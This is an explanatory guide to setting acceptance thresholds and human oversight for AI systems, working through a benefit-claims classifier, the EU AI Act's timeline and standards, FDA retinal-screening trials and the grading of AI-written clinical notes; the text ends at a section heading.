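# Acceptance Criteria and Human Oversight for AI Outputs: Setting Thresholds and Deciding Who May Override or Pause a System

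## What are acceptance criteria and human oversight?

An acceptance criterion for an AI system is a condition that an organisation sets before testing and that the system must meet to go into use or stay in use. Human oversight means that people monitor the system in operation and intervene when its outputs or behaviour require it. Organisations usually need both, because testing measures performance over many cases but cannot identify which future outputs will be wrong. People can examine individual outputs, though rarely all of them. This applies to classifiers, which sort cases into groups, to systems that write text, and to agents, which take actions such as sending a message or issuing a payment.

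### A worked example

Suppose a public agency receives 10,000 benefit claims each month, of which 500 are ineligible. A classifier scores every claim from 0 to 100 and flags those above 70. A caseworker reads each flagged claim before the agency decides whether to pay. In a typical month, the system flags 900 claims, of which 400 are ineligible and 500 are eligible. It misses the other 100 ineligible claims.

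| | Ineligible | Eligible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 500 | 900 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 9,000 | 9,100 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Four common measures come from this table. The last column applies them to a system that never flags anything.

| Measure | Meaning | Claims system | Flags nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of ineligible claims that the system flags | 400 / 500 = 80% | 0% |
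| Specificity | Share of eligible claims that it leaves alone | 9,000 / 9,500 = 94.7% | 100% |
| Precision | Share of flagged claims that are ineligible | 400 / 900 = 44% | No value |
| Accuracy | Share of all claims that it sorts correctly | 9,400 / 10,000 = 94% | 95% |

The system that flags nobody is useless, yet it is one percentage point more accurate because ineligible claims are rare. It is right about all 9,500 eligible claimants, which outweighs missing all 500 ineligible ones. Accuracy also counts every error equally. A missed ineligible claim costs the agency money, while a wrong flag may delay a payment that somebody needs for rent, and an agency may have good reason to weigh these errors differently.

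At 44% precision, more than half of the flagged claims that caseworkers review come from people who are entitled to the benefit. Caseworkers can't correct the 100 missed claims because they never see them. The agency wouldn't know how many claims were missed unless it checked some of those the system had passed. A random check of 500 unflagged claims would find only five or six ineligible ones, so sensitivity is much harder to measure in daily use than precision.

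### The parts of an acceptance criterion

A complete criterion for the claims system might require a sensitivity of at least 85% on a random sample of last year's claims, with the whole 95% confidence interval at or above 85%. If the system failed, the agency would not put it into use. This criterion has five parts: a metric (sensitivity), a test population (last year's claims), a pass mark (85%), a required certainty (the confidence interval) and a consequence of failing (the agency does not use the system).

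The metric should follow from the system's purpose. The EU's AI Act defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, and CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* repeats that definition in a draft European standard on logging. One metric is seldom enough. A system that flagged all 10,000 claims would have a sensitivity of 100% but wouldn't help the caseworkers decide which claims to review, so the agency needs a second criterion, perhaps a minimum precision or a maximum number of flags. For a system that drafts letters, the metric could be the share of letters in which a qualified reader finds no factual error. For an agent, it could be the share of tasks it completes without taking a forbidden action.

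The test population can change a result even when the system stays the same. If the agency tested on equal numbers of eligible and ineligible claims, with sensitivity and specificity as above, precision would be about 94%. On the agency's real claims, it is 44%. A supplier who quotes the 94% figure has calculated it correctly, but it applies only when half the claims are ineligible.

The required certainty accounts for the role of chance in test results. If the system catches 400 of 500 ineligible claims in a test, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values that fit the result) runs from about 76% to 83%, so the system clearly misses an 85% pass mark. If it catches 40 of 50, the observed sensitivity is again 80%, but the interval runs from about 67% to 89%, so the test is too small to show whether the system meets the mark. If a criterion doesn't state the required certainty,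 people can interpret such a result however suits them.

The consequence of failing is the easiest part to leave out, but without it the threshold is only a target. The agency could refuse the system, restrict it to simpler claims, or send it back for repair and a fresh test. If the system is already in use, the agency might pause it.

The pass mark and the cut-off are different, although people often call both a "threshold". The cut-off is the score above which the system flags a claim, here 70. Suppose the agency lowers it to 60 and the system then flags 1,500 claims, 450 of them ineligible. Sensitivity rises to 90% and precision falls to 30%. The agency catches 50 more ineligible claims but wrongly flags 550 more people. The pass mark is still 85%, and the system's observed sensitivity now exceeds it. Changing the cut-off trades one kind of error for another, while changing the pass mark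 alters what the organisation is willing to accept, so lowering the pass mark after a disappointing test defeats its purpose.

### What people can decide, and who decides it

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. It has two components, monitoring and intervening. Because oversight is deliberate, an organisation has to assign it, train people for it and give them time, rather than rely on someone happening to be nearby. Under this definition, oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe, regardless of the written procedure.

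Intervention covers several decisions that differ in scope. Approving a system means accepting it for use, normally on the evidence of its acceptance tests. Rejecting an output means declining to rely on it, as when a caseworker sets a flag aside and assesses the claim from scratch. Overriding an output means replacing it with one's own decision, for instance by paying a claim that the system had marked as ineligible. At 44% precision, a caseworker who judged every case correctly would clear 500 of the 900 claims flagged each month, and so would disagree with the system more often than not.

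Reversal happens after an output has had effects. If the agency has wrongly stopped a payment, it can restore the payment with arrears, but it cannot undo an eviction that followed. This limit matters more with AI agents, because an agent may send an email before a person can correct it, and nobody can recall an email that someone has read. The power to reverse an output is therefore a poor substitute for checking it beforehand when its effects are hard to undo.

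Pausing means stopping the whole system, or one of its uses, until stated conditions for restarting are met. A paused system should be in a safe state, where it does no further harm. The safe state depends on the task. If the claims system simply halted, 10,000 people a month would be left waiting for money, so it would be safer to pass their claims to manual processing. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the consolidated text of the Act's article on human oversight, also distinguishes overriding or reversing an output from stopping the system.

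These decisions fall to three roles. The approver accepts the system for use, the reviewer judges single outputs, and the stop authority may pause the system. In the agency, they might be the director of benefits, the caseworkers and a duty manager. A small organisation may have to give two roles to one person, but each role needs different information. The approver needs test results and a view of which errors the agency can tolerate. The reviewer needs the claimant's file. The stop authority needs totals, because if flags jumped from 900 a month to 2,000, each caseworker might notice only that they were busier than usual.

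Gaube and colleagues divide the work similarly. In their real-time layer, people deal with single outputs before they do harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient. In the systemic layer, people look at performance over many cases and may retrain or redesign the system. The compliance layer enforces legal and contractual duties. The layers do not match the three roles exactly, because approval comes before operation, but they support the same conclusion that the person who reads individual cases cannot easily see a slow decline across thousands of them.

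Organisations also expect different things from oversight. Gaube and colleagues distinguish handover, in which people take over when the system fails or reaches its limits, from error detection, in which they find and correct faulty outputs. The most demanding aim is synergy, in which person and system together do better than either alone. An agency that has staffed and trained only for handover should not count on error detection. Gaube and colleagues also warn that poor design can leave people with "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm". Caseworkers are in that position if they must answer for wrong decisions but have neither the time to read the file nor permission to depart from the score.

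### The EU AI Act in outline

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts AI systems by risk. It bans some practices and sets transparency duties for others. Its most extensive requirements apply to high-risk systems and include human oversight (Article 14) and accuracy (Article 15).

A system can be high-risk under the Act in two cases. In the first, the system is a product listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. In the second, the system has a use listed in Annex III. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives examples that include recruitment software, exam scoring and certain systems that control access to essential public and private services. A system that screens benefit claims would very probably fall into the last group.

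The Act divides duties between two kinds of organisation. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. If the benefits agency buys its classifier, the supplier is the provider and the agency is the deployer. If the agency builds the classifier and puts it into service under its own name, it is both.

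The rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113* reproduces the original timetable, under which they were due to apply to Annex III uses on 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products a year later. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both dates. The rules will now apply to Annex III uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The amending regulation lists the delay in technical standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected.

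### Harmonised standards and their status

The Act states its requirements in general terms, and harmonised standards are meant to turn them into technical specifications. The European Commission requests these standards, and two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, draft them in a joint committee. The Commission then checks the finished text against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. After that, a system that conforms to the standard has a presumption of conformity with the Act. The Commission explains that the burden of disproving compliance then falls on public authorities. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*, the presumption applies only to the extent that the standard covers a requirement, so following a standard on record-keeping does not create a presumption that a system meets the accuracy requirement.

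Only one such standard, EN 18286, is available. It sets out a quality management system, meaning the policies, controls and documentation a provider uses to run its development work. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) links it chiefly to Article 17 of the Act. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce, reported in February that the draft had failed its first vote, in an enquiry that drew 1,288 comments. CEN and CENELEC adopted a final version on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert.

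European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated on 21 October 2026, describes all the others as still in development, after CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The numbers below come from Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July data sheet from Luxembourg.

| Subject | Document | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286:2026 | Harmonised standard since 14 October 2026 |
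| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Draft, sent out for enquiry on 28 May 2026 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | Draft |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | Draft |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | Draft |
| Datasets | prEN 18284 | Draft |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | Draft |

The table does not include accuracy and robustness. In February, ETUC still described a draft on those two subjects as part 2 of the 18229 series, but by July part 2 covered transparency, and the Luxembourg sheet lists no separate part for accuracy among the major drafts. A text with the prefix "prEN" is a draft that can change without notice, and CEN forbids anyone to call it a European Standard. The logging draft is due to be published on 30 May 2027, six months before the Annex III rules apply. EN 18286 took another three months after adoption to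 gain legal effect.

Outsiders can see little of this work because confidentiality rules cover the drafts in progress. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman called on the Commission to make the process more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

International standards do not fill the gap. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, describes a management system for AI, but the European Commission considers its goals and definitions inconsistent with the quality management that the Act requires. According to Portail Qualité, two texts closer to acceptance testing and oversight, ISO/IEC 4213 on measuring performance and ISO/IEC 42105 on human oversight, were still in development in July. A provider preparing for December 2027 can therefore use a harmonised standard for quality management, but has to work out its pass marks and oversight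 arrangements from the Act itself.

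## How accurate must a system be, and how is that shown?

An organisation can base a pass mark on the performance of the people or system that the AI replaces, the consequences of each kind of error, a regulator's performance goal, or a combination of these. The pass mark is useful only if the test is large enough to show whether the system meets it.

### Matching current performance

Schnurr (2025), in *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act*, proposes that high-risk systems should generally at least match the average accuracy of people doing the same task. If a conventional technical system in common use is more accurate than people, its accuracy would become the minimum instead. Established AI systems could also set the minimum, but one exceptional product would not immediately make all its rivals unacceptable. A provider could still offer a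 less accurate system if it proved that other benefits outweighed the added risk.

*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) asks whether a system compared with people should match the average person or the best one, and whether it must outperform them on every metric or only one. In its example of skin cancer detection, a system that replaces dermatologists' yearly checks on high-risk patients should outperform dermatologists, while one that only supplements visits to a general practitioner could be less accurate and still help.

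The organisation also has to measure how accurately people do the task. The benefits agency would need to give its caseworkers and the classifier the same sample of claims, then compare both sets of decisions with a careful independent assessment. If the caseworkers were poor at the task, matching them would be a low standard. Another reason to require more than average human accuracy is that a single system repeats the same mistake in every similar claim, whereas caseworkers' mistakes vary from person to person. Schnurr considers requiring such a margin but finds it difficult to apply, because risks and benefits have no common scale.

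### Weighing the cost of each error

Costs can supply both a cut-off and a pass mark. Take a claim that has probability p of being ineligible. Let C_FP be the cost of a wrong flag (a false positive) and C_FN the cost of a missed case (a false negative). Flagging the claim has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, since the flag is wrong whenever the claim is eligible. Leaving it alone has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

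p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

Moving the terms with p to one side gives p × (C_FP + C_FN) > C_FP, so the system should flag when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The cut-off depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If a missed case costs nine times as much as a wrong flag, the cut-off is 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.10. Suppose 100 claims each have a 10% chance of being ineligible, and a wrong flag costs 1 unit. Flagging all of them produces about 90 wrong flags, which cost 90 units. Flagging none misses about ten ineligible claims at 9 units each, which also comes to 90. Above a probability of 0.10, flagging is cheaper. If the two costs were equal, the cut-off would be 0.50.

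The formula gives a clear answer about the two cut-offs considered earlier for the claims system if we assume that correct decisions cost nothing and that caseworkers have time to read every flagged claim.

| Rule | Missed claims | Wrong flags | Total cost (missed claim = 9, wrong flag = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | 500 | 0 | 4,500 |
| Flag scores above 70 | 100 | 500 | 1,400 |
| Flag scores above 60 | 50 | 1,050 | 1,500 |
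| Flag everybody | 0 | 9,500 | 9,500 |

Only 50 (8.3%) of the 600 flags that the lower cut-off adds are right. That is below the 10% at which flagging becomes worthwhile, so the total cost rises. The agency would gain from the lower cut-off only if it considered a missed claim more than 11 times as costly as a wrong flag (550 wrong flags / 50 right ones). Requiring 90% sensitivity from this system implies at least that ratio.

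We can use the same costs to set a pass mark. Suppose that caseworkers without the system find 350 of the 500 ineligible claims and wrongly query 300 eligible ones. Their 150 missed claims and 300 wrong queries cost 150 × 9 + 300 = 1,650 a month. A classifier that makes 500 wrong flags costs less only if it misses at most 127 ineligible claims, so the pass mark is a sensitivity of about 75%.

#### Why the scores must be calibrated

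A cut-off of 0.10 is a probability, but many systems produce scores that only look like probabilities. In the example, just 8.3% of claims scoring between 60 and 70 were ineligible. If someone read the 0.10 as a score of 10 out of 100, caseworkers would receive many claims that the agency should have paid without review. The agency can check calibration by grouping past claims by their stated probability and counting how many in each group were ineligible. About one in ten claims with a stated probability near 0.10 should be ineligible.

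Calibration can also fail when a system moves to a new population. Suppose a supplier calibrates a classifier on data in which half the claims are ineligible, and the agency uses it where only 5% are. If ineligible claims otherwise look the same in both places, a stated probability of 0.10 now corresponds to a true probability of about 0.006. To flag claims at a true probability of 0.10, the agency would have to set the threshold at a stated 0.68. Good calibration alone does not make a system useful. A classifier that gave every claim a probability of 0.05 would be perfectly calibrated at this agency but would give no basis for choosing which claims to flag.

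#### Who sets the costs?

Choosing the ratio is a moral judgement, although the arithmetic that follows is simple. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that putting a patient's death and a health service's efficiency on one scale is ethically controversial. Anyone who uses plain accuracy instead is still making this judgement, because accuracy sets the ratio at one to one. Metrics that merge several measures also contain a weighting, often one that is hard to see. The F-score, for instance, combines precision and sensitivity using a weight that has a non-linear effect. Setting a separate pass mark for each measure makes the choice easier to inspect.

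The people affected by errors may also disagree with those who estimate how serious the errors are. A ratio based only on the agency's budget would count the minutes a caseworker spends on a wrong flag but leave out the rent the claimant pays late as a result.

### When a regulator sets the number

Some regulators set the required accuracy themselves. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has done this for sensors that measure glucose continuously and can send readings to automatic insulin pumps. FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) sets legally binding thresholds for the share of sensor readings that must fall close to a laboratory blood measurement. The thresholds differ by glucose level.

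| Sensor reading | Within 15 mg/dL or 15% | Within 40 mg/dL or 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Below 70 mg/dL | More than 85% of readings | More than 98% |
| 70 to 180 mg/dL | More than 70% | More than 99% |
| Above 180 mg/dL | More than 80% | More than 99% |

The tolerance is in mg/dL for the lowest range and in per cent for the other two. The share of measurements within tolerance must exceed the required minimum even at the lower bound of its one-sided 95% confidence interval.

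The rule also requires that, in the study, the sensor never read below 70 when blood glucose is above 180, or above 180 when blood glucose is below 70. A patient who trusted a falsely high reading might take insulin when their glucose was already dangerously low. Because some errors can do more harm than others, the rule tolerates some small deviations, very few large ones, and no complete reversals.

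### What Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the AI Act, by contrast, sets no numerical threshold. It requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The provider must declare the accuracy level and the metrics in the instructions for use. Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* reproduces the text as amended in July 2026, in which Article 9 requires providers to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. Providers therefore choose the thresholds themselves but must set them before testing.

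According to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, the European Commission's request for standards uses "accuracy" to mean a system's ability to do its task, not the share of correct outputs. The appropriate level of accuracy depends on the system's intended purpose (*Recital 74*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). The provider's technical documentation must justify the choice of metrics and give the expected accuracy overall and for relevant groups of people.

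Standards are unlikely to supply the missing accuracy threshold. The Commission's Joint Research Centre wrote in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* that standards may be unable to prescribe thresholds for every system, but should make providers demonstrate that their own are appropriate. Accuracy now has a separate draft, Part 4 of the 18229 series, which CEN began on 4 August 2026. CEN describes the draft's scope as not specific to any sector, so it is unlikely to set a specific pass mark.

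#### Should providers choose the number?

The main argument for letting providers set the number is that the Act covers a wide range of uses. A sensitivity that is adequate for sorting job applications may be far too low for detecting cancer, and specificity matters more in some tasks than in others. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that uniform thresholds cannot work across all of them. Schnurr adds that thresholds that are too strict would keep useful systems off the market, while lenient ones would weaken protection of health and rights. A number in legislation is also slow to change when the technology improves.

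However, the provider has a commercial interest in choosing a threshold that its product already meets, and it does not suffer the consequences of most errors. In most cases, providers may assess their own conformity with the Act. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues write that outsiders often lack the access and resources to challenge the choice of metric or threshold. They fear that compliance could become superficial, with providers reporting conventional scores and paying little attention to the harm that errors cause.

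The glucose rule shows that regulators can set numbers when a device has one narrow purpose, a trusted reference measurement and well-understood harms. Few uses of AI meet all three conditions, so the argument against putting a single number in the Act is strong, but the argument against setting numbers for particular uses is much weaker. For this reason, Schnurr, whose project had support from think tank members including Amazon and Microsoft, recommends standards for individual risk domains, with average human accuracy as the general minimum.

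Until such standards exist, a deployer should treat the provider's declared accuracy as information about the product and set its own pass mark. The provider may have tested on a different population, and it cannot know how serious each error would be for the deployer.

### How IDx-DR passed its trial

IDx-DR detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. It examines photographs of both eyes and reports whether the patient has more than a mild form, without a doctor reading the images. In April 2018, it became the first autonomous diagnostic AI the FDA authorised in any field of medicine.

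Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites in the United States. Staff with no experience of eye photography took the pictures after four hours of training. Three readers at a specialist centre made the reference diagnosis by majority vote, using better images. The researchers could fully analyse 819 participants, of whom 198 had the eye disease the system was meant to detect and 621 did not.

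| | Goal | Value that the trial had to rule out | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 75% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 77.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

The results in the table come from a statistical model. By simple count, the system caught 173 of 198 cases (87.4% sensitivity) and correctly cleared 556 of 621 people without the disease (89.5% specificity). The model adjusted specificity because the researchers recruited extra patients with poorly controlled diabetes to find enough cases.

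The 95% interval for sensitivity extends down to 81.8%, more than three percentage points below the 85% goal. The trial could still succeed because its statistical test only had to rule out the null hypothesis that sensitivity was below 75%. The test allowed a 2.5% chance of wrongly rejecting that hypothesis, which in practice means that the lower end of the interval had to exceed 75%. For specificity, the lower end was 88.3%, well above both the test threshold of 77.5% and the goal of 82.5%.

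The 85% figure was the alternative hypothesis, the performance the planners assumed when calculating how many patients they needed. The standard formula confirms this. If true sensitivity is 85%, a trial needs 149 patients with the disease to have an 85% chance of ruling out a sensitivity of 75%, and 149 is the number in the paper.

But Abràmoff and colleagues also call 85% a "superiority endpoint" and report that the system exceeded it. In its decision summary, which Innolitics reproduces, the FDA calls 85% and 82.5% "performance thresholds" and does not mention 75% or 77.5%. The observed sensitivity did exceed 85%, but the trial did not show that the true sensitivity does, because a true value of 82% would also fit the data. With the same observed sensitivity, the researchers would have needed between 900 and 1,000 patients with the disease, instead of 198, to put the whole interval above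 85%.

The number chosen greatly affects what can pass. With 198 cases, a test of a system that truly catches 80% would have roughly a one-in-three chance of ruling out a true rate of 75%, but only about a 4% chance of an observed result above 85%.

#### Missing results and human performance

The headline figures leave out 73 people who completed the procedures. The reading centre had no complete diagnosis for 40 of them, and the system rejected the other 33 people's images as too poor to use. When the researchers assumed that the system was wrong about all 40, sensitivity fell to 80.7% (interval 76.7% to 84.2%). The interval still excludes 75%, but the estimate is below 85%. Ten of the 33 people with unusable images had the disease. Counting them as missed would give a sensitivity of 83%, although this is harsh because clinics should retest such patients or refer them to a specialist, according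 to the product's warnings. An acceptance criterion needs a rule for cases without a result, since leaving them out usually makes the system look more accurate than it is.

Abràmoff and colleagues also cite three earlier studies in which ophthalmologists, examining patients directly, had sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% against the same grading standard. All three are below the 75% that the trial ruled out, but none of these ophthalmologists examined the trial's patients. Because the three results vary so much, a pass mark based on human performance depends heavily on which study is used.

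The FDA weighed the two errors separately. A missed case may delay treatment, but the disease usually progresses slowly and later screenings offer another chance to find it. A wrong flag leads to an eye examination that people with diabetes should have every year anyway. The argument about missed cases depends on patients returning for screening, but fewer than half of people with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule, according to Abràmoff and colleagues. Some missed cases may therefore go undetected for longer than the FDA's argument suggests.

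### K221183 and a stricter kind of goal

A later device for the same disease, AEYE Health's AEYE-DS (FDA file number K221183), had to meet goals of the stricter kind. The lower end of the confidence interval had to be at least 82% for sensitivity and 87% for specificity. The company's summary in the FDA file, which Innolitics reproduces, shows that the device missed one of these goals in a secondary analysis.

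| | Observed | Lower confidence bound | Goal for the bound | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, one image per eye | 92.98% | 83.30% | 82% | Yes |
| Specificity, one image per eye | 91.36% | 88.22% | 87% | Yes |
| Sensitivity, two images per eye | 94.74% | 85.63% | 82% | Yes |
| Specificity, two images per eye | 88.64% | 85.18% | 87% | No |

The primary analysis used one image per eye and met both goals, though it met the sensitivity goal only narrowly. Only 57 of the participants the company could analyse had the disease, and the system detected 53 of them. If it had detected 52, the lower bound for sensitivity would have dropped to about 81% and the device would have failed. With two images per eye, the observed specificity was 88.64%, but its lower bound was not above 87%.

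The FDA cleared the device for use with either one or two images. AEYE Health argued that lower specificity would only send more people for unnecessary examinations, and that users would probably prefer the simpler method. It also wrote that the device would not miss true cases, but a sensitivity of 94.74% means that it missed three of the 57. Compared with one image, two images caught one more patient and wrongly flagged 11 more people. That may be worthwhile if a missed case is more than 11 times as harmful as a wrong flag, but the company gave no ratio.

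The goals were only part of the decision. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* record lists the result as "substantially equivalent", which means the FDA compared the device with one already on the market, in this case IDx-DR. IDx-DR would have narrowly missed the newer sensitivity goal, since its lower bound of 81.8% is below 82%. The newer goal is harder to meet than the older 85% goal because it applies to the lower bound.

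### How many test cases are enough?

The width of a confidence interval depends mainly on the number of relevant cases. For a share p measured on n cases, the 95% interval extends roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n) on either side of the result. Because n is under a square root, halving the width takes four times as many cases. The intervals below are for an observed sensitivity of 90%.

| Ineligible claims in the test | Caught | 95% confidence interval |
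|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 78.6% to 95.7% |
| 200 | 180 | 85.1% to 93.4% |
| 800 | 720 | 87.7% to 91.9% |
| 3,200 | 2,880 | 88.9% to 91.0% |

Only ineligible claims count towards n for sensitivity. At the benefits agency they make up 5% of all claims, so a random sample needs 4,000 claims to include about 200 of them. Even 200 may be too few, because if the whole interval must lie at or above 85%, a system with a true sensitivity of 90% would pass only a little more than half the time. To give that system a 90% chance of passing, the agency would need about 470 ineligible claims, which means a random sample of around 9,400 claims.

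Recruiting more people who are likely to have the condition, as in the IDx-DR study, reduces this burden. It also changes the mix of cases, and if more of them are severe, they may be easier to detect than those in daily use. The agency could add suspicious claims to its sample, but it would then have to correct its estimate of precision and check that the added claims were not unusually obvious.

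#### When a test finds no failures

A system that passes every test case may still fail in use. If the true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3 / n, which is known as the rule of three. After 300 cases with no failures, a failure rate of up to about 1% is still possible at 95% confidence. At that rate, a system that handles 10,000 claims a month could fail on about 100 of them.

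Showing that the failure rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without a failure, and more if there is even one failure. One failure in 300 cases is consistent with a failure rate as high as about 1.6%. Similarly, the glucose rule bans complete reversals, but a study that finds none can only show that they are rare. Release criteria for driverless cars concern much rarer events, so the number of cases needed becomes very large.

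All these calculations assume that each case adds new information. Ten photographs of one patient, or 300 near-copies of one claim, do not count as separate cases. Under the FDA's rules for retinal diagnostic software, manufacturers may not assume that samples from one patient are independent unless they can justify doing so.

### Why the pass mark must come before the results

Suppose the claims system has a true sensitivity of 80% and the agency tests it on 200 ineligible claims. If the agency decided before the test that the observed sensitivity must be at least 85%, the system has about a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the agency instead sets the threshold just below the observed result, any system will pass, even one with a true sensitivity of 60%, so a pass is no longer evidence of how sensitive the system is.

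A similar but less obvious problem arises if an agency keeps its 85% mark but tries different metrics, cut-offs or subsets of claims until one gives a pass. If a bad system has a 2.5% chance of passing each of ten independent criteria, it has a 22% chance of passing at least one. Picking the best version after the test causes the same problem. If five versions all have a true sensitivity of 80% and the agency tests each on a separate sample of 100 ineligible claims, the best observed result will be about 85% on average. The apparent improvement is luck and would probably disappear in a fresh test.

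The IDx-DR trial guarded against choosing a threshold to fit the results. The researchers fixed the analysis plan in advance, and an outside company locked the system before the trial began and kept the results from the manufacturer until the data were final. For AEYE-DS, the 87% threshold was set before the results were known, so readers can see that the device missed that goal. If the company had chosen 85% after seeing a lower bound of 85.18%, the table would show four passes.

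An organisation may discover that its original acceptance threshold was wrong, for example because it underestimated the harm caused by wrongly flagging a case. It can then change the threshold, provided that it records the old one and the reason for the change, and retests the system on cases that were not used to decide on the change.

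## How is free text judged when there is no single right answer?

A classifier that sorts benefit claims is easy to score because each claim is either eligible or not. Free text is harder to score because two good summaries of the same medical consultation may not share a single sentence, so comparing a summary's wording with a reference answer reveals little about its accuracy. Graders can instead split the text into single statements of fact and check each one against a source, such as a transcript or a case file.

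### Turning a text into claims

Graders have to check the text against its source in both directions. They look in the source for support for each claim, which exposes wrong and invented statements. They also list the facts in the source that the text should contain, then look for each of them in the text. Without this second check, a one-line summary could get a perfect score.

For *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues recruited 50 doctors to check 450 notes that GPT-4 had written from transcripts of primary care consultations. Two doctors checked each note, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. An error counted as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected.

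| | Inventions | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Sentences with an error | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of inventions) | 286 (17% of omissions) |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

Asgari and colleagues conclude that inventions are more likely than omissions to cause harm, since a larger share of them are major. But the notes contained more than three times as many major omissions as major inventions, so a test that counted only inventions would have missed most of the serious errors. The totals also combine 18 versions of the system, each tested on 25 consultations. One version produced 25 major inventions and another produced one.

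An expert-written text is a poor substitute for the original source. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited 98 reference notes written by clinicians from two public datasets and found that every one differed from its transcript in at least one material way.

The grading guide also has to define a single claim. A prescription for 500 mg of a drug three times a day could be one claim or three (drug, dose and frequency). Another choice is whether a fact counts as missing if it appears in the wrong section of the note, since a doctor looking for allergies might not see one listed elsewhere.

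### A note with 20 claims

Suppose an AI tool drafts a note with 20 claims about a patient with arthritis. The transcript contains 20 facts that belong in the note. Graders find three errors.

| Transcript | Note | Type of error | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methotrexate 10 mg once a week | Methotrexate 10 mg once a day | Wrong | Major |
| Nothing about sleep | Patient sleeps badly | Invented | Minor |
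| Allergic to penicillin | Nothing about allergies | Omitted | Major |

Two of the 20 claims are wrong or invented, an error rate of 10% per claim. One of the 20 facts is missing, an omission rate of 5%. Neither rate measures how serious a mistake is, and taking methotrexate daily instead of weekly can be fatal. The error rate per document is 100%, because the only note contains an error.

The two rates can also rank systems differently. Leaving omissions aside, suppose two systems each write 100 notes of 20 claims. System A makes one error in each of 40 notes, and nearly all are trivial. System B makes five errors in each of eight notes, including a wrong dose in every one of those notes.

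| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims out of 2,000 | 40 (2%) | 40 (2%) |
| Notes with at least one error | 40 (40%) | 8 (8%) |
| Notes with a major error | 2 (2%) | 8 (8%) |

The systems are equally good per claim, and B looks five times better per note. Yet A endangers fewer patients.

Adding harmless true sentences lowers the error rate per claim. One wrong dose among 50 correct sentences gives an error rate of about 2%, and another 50 correct sentences would halve it without making the patient any safer. The error rate per note, by contrast, tends to rise with length because longer notes offer more chances for error. If 2% of claims are wrong and errors are independent, a note with 20 claims has a 33% chance of containing an error (1 − 0.98^20), and a note with 40 claims has a 55% chance.

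The most useful pass mark for safety is therefore a limit on the share of notes with a major error, together with a looser limit for minor errors. If the limit for major errors were 1%, the rule of three implies that the test would need about 300 notes with no major errors. Published error rates help little in setting such a limit unless they also use the note as the unit. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, lists reported rates of invented content from 1.47% to 61.6%. The lowest figure matches Asgari and colleagues' rate per sentence.

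### Grading errors by consequence

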